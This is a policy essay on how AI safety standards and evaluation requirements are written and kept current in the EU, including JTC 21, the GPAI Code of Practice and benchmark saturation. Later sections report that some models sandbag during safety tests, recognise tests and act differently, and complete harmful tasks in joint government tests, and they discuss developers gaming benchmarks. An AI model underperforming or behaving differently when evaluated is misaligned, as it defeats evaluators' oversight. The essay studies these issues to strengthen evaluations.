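In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants declare their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission already applies similar rules to its own expert groups. The group argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards because the Court of Justice had held that they form part of EU law.

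The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The Commission had said that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called this position difficult to reconcile with recent case law. She put thirteen questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

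In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely and assess the results. Seven of its officials were registered as observers, and about a dozen had reviewed every draft in February 2025. The Commission resisted the demands for openness, arguing that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the Court's ruling on access does not extend to drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would damage CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

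The Commission also said that it held no document showing which companies or organisations the experts came from, because the internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. This weakens its case, because it requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have secured appropriate representation, and officials can hardly judge those reports without knowing who employs the experts.

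CEN and CENELEC sent their own reply, which the Commission attached. They cited the public enquiry on every finished draft and, beyond their usual practice, a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can use all of these to follow how the work is going, but not to find out who argued for what.

Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she said the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts at inclusion, but important transparency issues remained. The Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

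Anjinho's decision, dated 25 November 2026 and announced two days later, found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society participation. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions, which are not binding. She did not rule on whether JTC 21 is balanced, because her mandate covers EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations.

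### Remedies and what they cost

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, limits the weight of any one interest. Participants are grouped into categories, typically producers, users and people with a general interest. Under the customary test in ANSI's rules, no category may hold more than a third of the seats on a body that approves a safety standard, or a majority on other bodies. ANSI also prohibits any interest from dominating the process, but requires a check only if an affected party complains in writing.

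If the one-third limit applied to the 143 people in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, with consultants counted as industry, 91 more members from other groups would have to join or 46 from industry would have to leave. In Europe, however, the national bodies vote, so a limit would do more good in their mirror committees. Industry held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch committee, and civil society held two of the 89 on the British one. Such a limit deprives the committee of some expertise and encourages companies to send allies who are counted in another group.

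The four European grants that pay people to take part total about €4.2 million a year, less than a large developer might spend on a few senior researchers. Deciding whom to pay is harder, because a funder that chooses which groups receive money also chooses which interests are represented on the committee. The four categories that the European grants cover date from 2012, and none includes children, ethnic minorities or the patients of a hospital that an attacker has shut down. However, the Commission has funded some other experts through separate grants, and groups such as 5Rights and Equinet do take part.

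On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from a Greek open-technology organisation, reports that the regulation would require standards bodies to publish a list of all stakeholders who help develop each standard. The Commission had earlier cited data protection as a reason for keeping such lists private, but some national bodies, including the French, British and Dutch ones, already publish theirs.

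The proposal is also meant to include more groups. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that it would widen participation for smaller firms, and Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source communities to benefit. SBS, which represents small firms, and two other business groups welcome the aims in their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) but call for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies.

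Publishing minutes is harder than publishing participants' names, because standards bodies earn money from their texts and an engineer may be less willing to admit a weakness in her employer's product if a journalist can quote her. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each decision with the reasons for it and any serious objection, but leave out who said what.

Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission told the Ombudsman that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. A ban on conflicts would do that, but members could still be required to declare them. Consultants, for example, could name the clients who pay for their time and still attend. Some would lose clients who prefer to stay anonymous, which seems acceptable when the text has legal effect. The Commission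 has itself acted on a conflict of interest. It had used the consultancy EY to assess earlier standards, but confirmed that EY, which has people in JTC 21, would not assess the AI standards.

### When nearly all the experts depend on the companies

Suppose researchers invent a test for whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators, and only twenty people understand it well. Fifteen work for frontier developers, four work for a non-profit laboratory that relies on those developers for grants and access to models, and one works for a government institute. A committee has to decide whether to require the test.

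Under ANSI's one-third limit, a committee of twelve could include four developer representatives. If the non-profit staff count as independent because of their employer, they can take four more seats, and the committee will look balanced although eight of its members depend on the companies. If they count as industry because of their funding, at most one of the eight remaining members will understand the test. The rest will have to rely on the developers' explanations, which is the situation Wagner described.

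Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave only one person on the committee. Declarations would at least tell readers how dependent the experts are, but in this case nearly all of them would be the same. Grants could pay other scientists to learn the method, but that might take a year, so they would help more with the next test than with this one. The grants should come from a pooled source that no single developer controls, such as a levy like the one that funds American accounting standards.

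As with biological weapons, the technical experts could specify the measurement while others set the limit. Developers' staff work for rival companies, so they have some incentive to expose each other's tricks when they write the procedure, but they would all benefit from a test that every model passes. People with no stake in the result should therefore decide whether the test is good enough to require, after the government institute or a paid outside team has repeated it on at least one model.

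This division is imperfect because technical choices can conceal decisions about risk. For example, a model will look less dangerous if the test gives it one attempt at a task instead of a hundred. Members without technical training would need the right to have the test rerun with different settings, and a budget for it. Asking for a rerun takes much less expertise than designing the test.

Developers would still control access to their models, so the right to a second run means little unless the law or a contract requires them to cooperate. The government institute also recruits from the same small group of people, and some of its staff will hope to work for a developer later. A waiting period before they may do so would reduce this conflict of interest but also make the institute's jobs harder to fill.

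## How a standards body reaches a decision

A decision rule determines how much support a text needs and who judges whether it has enough. The bodies that might write AI safety standards use four main rules: consensus as ISO and IEC define it, weighted voting by countries, the "rough consensus" of internet engineers, and drafting by independent chairs who consult widely and then decide the final text themselves.

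### Consensus in ISO and IEC

Consensus allows some dissent, and under the 2026 ISO/IEC procedures the committee's chair judges how much is too much, in consultation with the secretary. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if its supporters raise it at a minuted meeting and an important part of the interests concerned maintains it. The chair must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but may go ahead if the attempt fails. When consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating countries can be enough.

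National bodies then vote on the finished draft, usually twice. Each time, at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. The second condition can be harder to meet. If only twenty participating countries vote, a result of 14 to 6 meets the first condition but not the second. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. A country that thinks a standard tolerates too much risk must therefore state its objection in technical terms for its vote to count.

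### Weighted votes in Europe

In CEN and CENELEC, the committee chair also looks for consensus before sending a draft to a vote. If the chair can't find it, a majority of the national members can send the draft forward, with any sustained opposition on record. The national bodies then vote, and the rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026) set a different threshold for each organisation:

- In CEN, at least 55% of the votes must be in favour, and they must come from countries with at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting.
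- In CENELEC, more than half of the votes must be in favour, and so must at least 71% of the weighted votes. The weights run from 3 for Iceland and Malta to 29 for France, Germany, Italy, Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

Each JTC 21 standard follows the rules of the organisation leading the work on it. If the Commission requested the standard, officials count the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for only the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU and a few neighbours. CEN's *Voting policy* traces this double count to a 2022 EU regulation.

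The double count in CEN's rules can change the result. Suppose Germany and the five members outside the EEA oppose a draft and everyone else supports it. The opponents represent about 41% of the population in the full count, which is enough to defeat the draft. Among EEA members, however, Germany is the only opponent, with 18% of the population, so the draft passes. If the full membership approves a draft that the EEA members reject, CEN's Technical Board discusses it, and if the board can't agree, the EEA members decide by weighted vote.

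Developers can act only through the national positions, but they can stop a draft by persuading a few countries. Germany, France and Austria together have just over 35% of the EEA members' population, so under CEN's rules they could defeat a requested standard that the other 26 members supported. Even an urgent amendment to address a safety problem, which CEN and CENELEC aim to complete within four months, needs a weighted vote.

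### Rough consensus and independent chairs

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, tries to avoid voting. Anyone can join an IETF group, so a vote would favor whichever company sent the most people. Instead, participants sometimes hum for or against a proposal so that the chair can gauge opinion, and then discuss the objections. Pete Resnick explains in his 2014 memo *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that a group has rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accepted them all. One person with a sound technical objection can therefore hold up a proposal that a hundred others like, but an objection that the group has already answered need not stop a proposal, even if a hundred people repeat it.

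IETF engineers also value "running code", meaning that someone has built the proposal and shown that it works. Two laboratories could test a proposed AI evaluation similarly by running it on the same model and comparing their results. But no experiment can settle an objection about acceptable risk, so a chair who declares that the group has "answered" one is making the decision for the group.

In chair-led drafting, a public authority appoints experts as chairs, who publish drafts, collect comments and have explicit power to choose what to keep. Participants advise the chairs but don't vote.

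### A committee of twenty

Suppose a committee has 11 developers, 4 academics, 3 civil society members and 2 officials. Someone proposes a new evaluation duty, which all the developers oppose and everyone else supports. Later, the developers propose weakening an existing duty, and the other nine members oppose the change. Everyone votes both times.

| Rule | New duty | Weakening an existing duty |
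|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (11 of 20) | Fails, 9 to 11 | Passes, 11 to 9 |
| Two-thirds (14 of 20) | Fails, 9 to 11 | Fails, 11 to 9 |
| Consensus | Fails | Fails |
| No category above a third of the votes, then simple majority | Passes, 9 to 4.5 | Fails, 4.5 to 9 |

In the last row, the nine other members keep one vote each and the developers share 4.5 votes, a third of the new total of 13.5.

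Developers get what they want both times under a simple majority and neither time under the limit on categories. The two-thirds rule and consensus protect whatever is already in place. Most evaluation duties for frontier models do not exist yet, so those two rules currently favour developers. Once a duty exists, the same rules make it harder for developers to remove it, but also harder for anyone to replace it when the test becomes obsolete.

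Letting duties expire unless the committee renews them would remove obsolete ones. But under every rule in the table except the limit on categories, developers could also end a duty by blocking its renewal. A safer arrangement would require the committee to reconsider each duty by a fixed date but keep it in force until the members agree on a replacement.

The limit on categories also needs a voting threshold. Under a two-thirds threshold, the new duty would pass, but it would fail if a single supporter changed sides. In a committee that works by consensus, the limit might not help at all, because the developers would still be an important interest with a sustained objection, however few seats they had.

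Abstentions can also make the two-thirds test easier to pass. If the four academics abstain on the proposal to weaken a duty, the developers have 11 of 16 votes, or 69%, which is enough. The ISO/IEC limit on negative votes would still block the proposal, because the five remaining opponents cast 31% of the votes.

Under rough consensus, the chair would ask why the developers object to the new duty. If they can show that the test gives erratic results, the committee should fix the test first, even if only one developer has noticed the problem. If they object only to the cost, and the committee has properly considered that objection, the chair could in principle go ahead, but few chairs would do so when every company that has to run the test objects. Independent chairs could write the duty into their draft anyway, but if the result is a voluntary code, the developers can refuse to sign it.

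### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The EU used chair-led drafting for its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these duties, ran the process and appointed the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the opening meeting on 30 September 2024 involved nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. The European Commission (2024) had already received almost 430 submissions in a consultation.

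The participants divided into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical measures to reduce risk, and risk management inside companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on technical measures. After each draft, participants could speak at a meeting or send written comments within two weeks. Developers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs.

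The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after the opening meeting. It was about two months late but still quicker than JTC 21's first harmonised standard, which took more than three years.

The safety provisions in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included provisional performance indicators, some of them quantitative. The chairs dropped these from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. This avoided setting numbers that might soon have been wrong, but it also removed a measure that outsiders could have used to judge whether a developer had done enough, which a report of the developer's actions may not show.

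The third draft contained 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk (the most capable or widely used models). The final safety chapter has ten, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. One commitment can contain many measures, so the lower count does not show that the chapter became weaker. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures across the whole code.

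The range of compulsory risks shows more clearly who gained and lost. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but by the third draft it was only something for developers to consider. The final chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Groups concerned with discrimination could object to the change in their comments on the third draft but had no vote. Written comments closed on 30 March, and the next version the chairs published was the final one.

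### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

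Signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes enforcement more predictable for signatories, because the European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Signing does not fully protect them, however, because the code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act.

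Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, and a company that refuses can still show compliance by its own methods, but it has to persuade the AI Office that those methods are good enough. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance, but this does not mean that every measure in it is necessary.

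A better reply is that the Act leaves the methods open, so any useful code has to add detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, but a law can require more than companies already do. Kaplan's objection would be much stronger if his statement had identified a measure that served none of the Act's purposes.

Other critics thought developers had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, argued in 2025 that the separate workshops gave developers privileged access to the chairs. The Commission justified the workshops on the grounds that the code was addressed mainly to developers, and said the AI Office was ensuring transparency about the discussions. The chairs did need to hear some of what developers knew about their models, but people outside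 the workshops could not challenge what developers said about cost or feasibility. The chairs could have kept the workshops and published each significant argument, with their response, before the next round of comments.

It is hard to say how much the workshops changed the text. Dropping the performance indicators probably suited developers, but the chairs also had good reasons to distrust early numbers. If CSET is right about current practice, developers did not simply get the chairs to write existing practice into the text.

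### Reviewing the code

According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years. The first review is therefore due by the summer of 2027. The office may also propose a streamlined procedure for updates, and may support formal updates when the technology or the risks change.

The AI Office can affect how companies apply the code without changing its text. It can issue guidance, and it chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to help them apply the code consistently. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, considered how information about models' real-world use could complement pre-release tests. Such discussions could change what developers do, so critics of the workshops have reason to watch the taskforce too.

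Changing the text itself requires the signatories' cooperation. The European Commission says it will share any update with them and invite them to sign the new version, and they may withdraw at any time. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu urged the Commission to combine regular reviews with emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. If each signatory must first agree to the new text, an emergency update would bind only those that accept it. To prevent this, signatories would have to agree in advance to follow such updates for a limited period, perhaps six months, while the AI Office consulted everyone else.

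### Comments and appeals

Participants who can't vote depend heavily on how a body handles their comments. ISO and IEC committees must respond to every comment. If two participating countries disagree with the secretariat's plan for moving a draft forward, the committee has to discuss it at a meeting. In CEN and CENELEC, the public enquiry lasts 12 weeks, and the committee must decide what to do about each comment. If it meets to discuss them, it should make it as easy as possible for commenters to take part. These duties make it harder to ignore an inconvenient point, although a one-line refusal would probably satisfy them.

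Comments generally have to arrive before the final vote to change the text. During that vote, which lasts six weeks in ISO and IEC and eight in CEN and CENELEC, national bodies can reject the text but can't make their approval conditional on changes. The committee keeps any technical comments for the next review. CEN and CENELEC make an exception if the Technical Board approves limited changes that would prevent a deficient standard. This exception could be useful for AI evaluations if researchers discovered during the vote that models had been trained on the test questions.

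An ISO or IEC appeal must come from a participating country's national body, so a consumer group that objects to a standard would have to persuade its national body to appeal. The grounds include harm to public interests such as safety, health or the environment, but an appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or concern content that might damage the organisation's reputation. An appeal against SC 42, the international AI committee, goes first to its parent committee, then to the management boards and finally to the governing councils. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote. In CEN and CENELEC, by contrast, the Technical Board cannot simply note a standard's approval if there is an appeal after a successful vote.

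The IETF is more open. Any participant can appeal a chair's decision, first to the director for that area of work and then to the organisation's senior bodies. This is a useful safeguard because chairs have so much discretion over what counts as agreement.

The Commission's account of how the chairs drafted the Code of Practice mentions neither a duty to answer each comment nor a right of appeal. Developers could manage without either because they could refuse to sign. Civil society groups had no comparable way to withhold consent, so they needed written answers from the chairs more than developers did.

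### When a body cannot agree

ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, although the committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. In CEN and CENELEC, if a second public enquiry shows no consensus, the committee must abandon the draft or consider publishing it as a different kind of document.

The main alternative is a technical specification, which is meant for subjects that are still developing or on which experts do not yet agree. CEN and CENELEC review these specifications at least every three years and allow competing ones. A committee that disagreed about two tests for dangerous capabilities could publish both, let laboratories run them on the same models, and then use the results to choose between them. But only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so a developer that followed a technical specification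 would gain no legal presumption of conformity.

If the members disagree about acceptable risk, a public authority can settle the question, for example by issuing a common specification. The AI Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate Code of Practice was ready by 2 August 2025. The chairs finished the code about three weeks before that deadline. This fallback probably made developers more willing to cooperate, since they could refuse to sign a code but would have had to obey the Commission's rules.

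## Evaluation requirements that can be revised

A committee has to vote on a requirement again less often if the text states the duty and leaves the test to an annex. A smaller group can then replace the test when it stops working, while the duty stays in force. If the requirement itself names the test, members must reopen the requirement to replace it.

### The parts of an evaluation requirement

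A complete evaluation requirement has seven parts. The examples below concern a model that might carry out cyberattacks.

| Part | Example | When it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Damaging cyberattacks become more common | Rarely, and by public decision |
| Capability | Breaking into a defended company network without human help | When attackers start to use models differently |
| Test | Thirty simulated networks | Often, as models master the tasks or the answers leak |
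| Effort | The tools, attempts and computing budget the model gets | Often, as tools improve |
| Threshold | The model breaks into at least half of the networks | The tolerated level rarely, the score that represents it with every new test |
| Action | No release until safeguards block such attacks | Rarely, and by public decision |
| Retest | After six months, or sooner if better tools appear | The rule rarely, the date after every test |

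Drafters are most likely to forget elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out what a trained model can do, for example with better prompts or more time to reason. NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that without good elicitation, evaluators may miss abilities that a model does not display under its default settings.

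Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a given network on each independent attempt. It has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a more than 99% chance in a hundred. If the threshold is breaking into half of the networks, the same model could therefore count as safe or dangerous depending on the number of attempts, which many requirements would leave to the developer.

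Some kinds of test are also easier to repeat than others. In a taxonomy of biological safety tests, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes benchmarks, red-team exercises in which people attack a model interactively, and controlled studies that compare people using the model with people using other resources, such as internet search. A benchmark can run automatically on every new model. A controlled study gives better evidence of what people can do with a model, but it needs new participants each time, so a rule that required one every month would probably fail.

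### Four criteria for a test

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed four criteria for evaluations of general-purpose AI (GPAI).

Internal validity means that a result is true of the test setting and does not come from a faulty method. Scores can change when evaluators rephrase the questions, and results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, have varied noticeably over ten runs. Scores on small tests are even less certain. If a model solves half the tasks on a 40-task benchmark, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. NAAIMES advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one part of the data and take the final score from the rest, typically 20 to 30% of the items. On the same benchmark, the final score would then rest on only 8 to 12 tasks.

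A test result has external validity if it predicts how the model will behave outside the test. Paskov and colleagues cite Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, which measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. The tests did not measure compliance after further training, which anyone who downloaded the model could use to remove its safeguards cheaply.

A test is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. It is portable if other institutions can run it on their own equipment without much extra engineering. A test that gives the same score every time, but runs on internal software that only the developer can use, is reproducible but not portable.

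The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate the first three criteria, according to a footnote in the NAAIMES guidance. The footnote does not list portability, which matters in Europe because, under the AI Act, the AI Office or independent experts acting for it can run evaluations, in addition to those that developers run.

These criteria can conflict. Publishing the questions and code helps others reproduce a result, but it also lets the questions leak into training data, which damages internal validity. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend secure release. In a paper summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute similarly favours sharing as much as possible but withholding dangerous datasets and methods for defeating safeguards.

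### What governments found when they tested together

Government institutes ran into most of these problems in their third joint test, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). All of the network's ten members except the United States took part. They were more interested in learning how to test AI agents than in ranking the models.

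In the Singapore-led part of the exercise, two models acted as agents on tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The agents behaved acceptably in about 46% and 23% of cases on average. In an earlier exercise based on conversation, the best results were about 99%. Seah and colleagues caution that the models, topics and amounts of data differed, but think the drop suggests that agents are harder to make safe.

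An overall pass rate of this kind would make a poor threshold. Refusing counted as a pass on malicious tasks and a failure on harmless ones. A model could therefore improve its score by becoming more careful or more useful, and no one could tell which from the total. The French team recommended reporting each type of task separately.

One model did eight percentage points better in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. The Canadian team examined the transcripts and concluded that the model was worse in Farsi at using the tools it needed to carry out harmful instructions, not more cautious. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves, so a regulator that accepted the Farsi score without setting a retest date would be relying on a temporary weakness for safety.

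Two other models graded the agents' behaviour. They disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. If a requirement allows automatic grading, it should also specify the grader and its version, because replacing the grader could change whether a model meets the threshold.

The UK led the other part of the exercise, on cybersecurity. The British, Australian and EU institutes ran two openly available models on two sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts per task. Doubling the limit on how much text each model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. A stronger model might have benefited more from the higher limit, so Seah and colleagues advise evaluators to find the point of diminishing returns before each test and set the limit above it.

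They also found faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. A developer has little reason to look for such faults if a low score allows it to release its model, so evaluation requirements should make someone check the failed tasks.

### A taskforce to keep the standards current

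Paskov and colleagues argue that a fixed standard for evaluations may do harm. Best practice is still developing, so a rigid standard could tie evaluators to old methods and discourage them from trying new ones. The extra work of meeting it might deter people from entering a field that is short of talent. The standard could also give governments a false sense of security and lead them to neglect other ways of managing risk.

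These mechanisms are plausible, but Paskov and colleagues offer little evidence of how large the effects would be. Having no standard is also a problem, because each developer can then choose the test that suits it. Their proposed solution is a permanent taskforce that would publish updated standards about every twelve months, or sooner after a qualified alert. It would also identify cases where a standard would not improve safety.

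The taskforce could belong to the scientific panel or the Advisory Forum, both of which the AI Act created. Members of the scientific panel must be independent of industry, which would protect the taskforce from capture, but it would then have to consult developers to learn what they know. The Advisory Forum can include industry experts, and the European standards body CEN has a permanent seat there, which could help the taskforce's work reach international standards bodies. Either way, developers would have to commit to giving the taskforce detailed documentation and access to their models, including versions without safety measures.

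The taskforce would have too many jobs. It would write the standards, approve outside evaluators, and audit evaluations by those evaluators, the developers and the AI Office. If one of its standards was poor, its auditors would be reluctant to say so. Its members could also include people from firms that audit models, who would then help decide whether to approve their competitors. The proposal would be stronger if the taskforce wrote the standards and another body approved the evaluators.

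### How tests wear out

A benchmark can become saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the strongest models, in little more than a year. When Epoch AI, a research group, launched the fourth tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A threshold of 50% would have looked remote at launch, but 14 months later the best model scored nearly twice that.

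A test of dangerous capabilities can saturate, as a test of mathematical ability like FrontierMath can. Once the strongest models all exceed the threshold, the test cannot show which of them needs stronger safeguards. It would still be useful, because a model that solves nearly every task has shown the ability, and a low score from a weaker model may be reassuring.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, was no longer useful, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks in OpenAI's audit rejected correct solutions. Because leaked problems raise scores and faulty checks lower them, no simple correction can fix the results.

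Tests of good behaviour need fresh questions more urgently than tests of dangerous capabilities, because a leak can make models look safer than they are. For example, if the questions in a test of whether models refuse harmful requests leak, developers can train their models to refuse those particular requests. A leak of the answers to a hacking test makes models look more dangerous than they are, which may lead developers to take unnecessary precautions.

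One remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that grades models on data reserved for this purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will begin with models that process both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Secret questions should stay useful for longer than public ones, though perhaps not indefinitely. If evaluators test a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions, so the evaluators need its agreement not to keep them.

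### Models that recognise a test

Fresh questions do not help if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In the third joint test, an agent completed a task that involved inventing a false identity and applying for a US Social Security number, then added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In English alone, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to realise it was in a simulation. They attribute much of this to unrealistic tools, but the tools did not explain every case.

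These agents carried out harmful tasks, perhaps because they treated the situation as unreal, so the test may have made them look worse than they would be in use. It is more dangerous for a test to make a model look safer than it is. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the latest International AI Safety Report contains evidence that some models have begun to underperform during safety tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

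NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report whenever a model mentions being tested, and discuss how this might affect the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that researchers do not yet know how to measure this. A requirement could treat a good score as inconclusive if the transcripts show that the model recognised the test, and make the developer repeat the test in a more realistic setting. However, this would give developers a reason to train models not to mention their suspicions, which would hide the problem, so the rule would work better if it also banned such training.

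### One requirement written twice

The table's cyberattack example can become a requirement in two ways. The first names an invented benchmark, NetBreach, and a pass mark:

> Before releasing a model, the developer must run NetBreach 1.0. It may not release a model that breaks into 15 or more of the 30 networks.

The second names an outcome and leaves the tests to an annex:

> A developer may not release a model that can break into a defended company network without human help, unless safeguards reliably prevent this. Before release, and every six months afterwards, the developer must run every test in the current annex, with the tools and budget that a well-funded criminal group could obtain. Annex 3.0.0 requires NetBreach 2.0, with at least ten attempts at each of 30 networks. The threshold is 9 networks, and the annex expires on 30 June 2027.

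The first version gives more certainty because an engineer can tell on the day of the test whether the company may release its model. But the company would still comply if the answers had leaked, or if the model was good at a kind of attack that NetBreach does not include. Under the second version, lawyers could argue at length about what a "defended" network is. The annex restores much of the certainty if passing every test creates a presumption of conformity. Developers would also need to know that the annex in force when they begin testing will apply until they finish, up to a limit of perhaps 60 days.

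The first version helps comparability by giving every developer the same test every year, but it does not fix the effort, so one company could allow a single attempt at each network and another could allow ten. The second version makes results comparable within each edition of the annex. To link two editions, the annex's maintainers can run both tests on the same models. Suppose three models break into 8, 15 and 22 networks under NetBreach 1.0, but only 3, 9 and 16 under the harder NetBreach 2.0. The old threshold of 15 then corresponds to about 9 on the new test. Three models are too few for a precise conversion, but if no models took both tests, the maintainers would have to guess the new threshold.

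A developer could game the first version by giving the model poor tools, or by training it to do badly on tasks that resemble NetBreach. The second version makes this riskier, because a developer that knows its model can break into real networks violates the duty regardless of the model's score. Requiring every test in the annex also stops developers from picking the easiest one. But developers would have good reason to lobby the group that maintains the annex, since a change from 9 networks to 12 would look technical and could allow a dangerous model onto the market.

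Version numbers can help control this. NAAIMES recommends a numbering system that separates error corrections, small additions and major design changes. A technical group could issue the first two on its own authority, after checking that they do not shift the scores of its reference models. Anything that changes the meaning of the threshold would go to the public authority that decided how much risk to tolerate.

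The standard should say what happens if a test expires before the group agrees on a new one. Failing the old test should still block a release, but passing it should no longer create a presumption of conformity. This would give developers a reason to help the group agree on a replacement.

The annex should describe each test publicly and keep only the tasks secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House has finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without such documents, outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials had made a test stricter or more lenient.

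For frontier models, the second version is better as long as somebody has the money and staff to maintain the annex. Otherwise, the second version would soon consist of an outdated test and a vague duty, while the first would at least be clear.

### NIST's first draft and the Forum's requests

NIST left specific tests out of its proposed international standard because it judged that the field was developing too fast for detailed technical rules. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) instead outlines a general framework, with definitions, advice on setting objectives, and appendices for examples and current methods. The outline also notes that evaluation results generally hold only for a limited time, which supports including a retest date.

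NIST calls the document a "zero draft" because the agency writes it before any standards committee begins work. Jesse Dunietz, who leads the agency's work on AI standards, explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST uses this method because people want some standards as soon as possible and want a wider range of experts to contribute. NIST chooses a topic after consultation, publishes an outline, collects comments, and then writes and revises a full draft. Anyone can comment without joining a committee. The method also removes the advantage that companies gain in JTC 21 by supplying the first draft.

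NIST will then send the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 accepts the project, NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor, and it does not expect to maintain the text. The process has not yet been as fast as promised. At the end of July 2026, more than ten months after comments closed, NIST still listed only an outline for the testing standard, although it had published a full draft of a companion standard on documentation.

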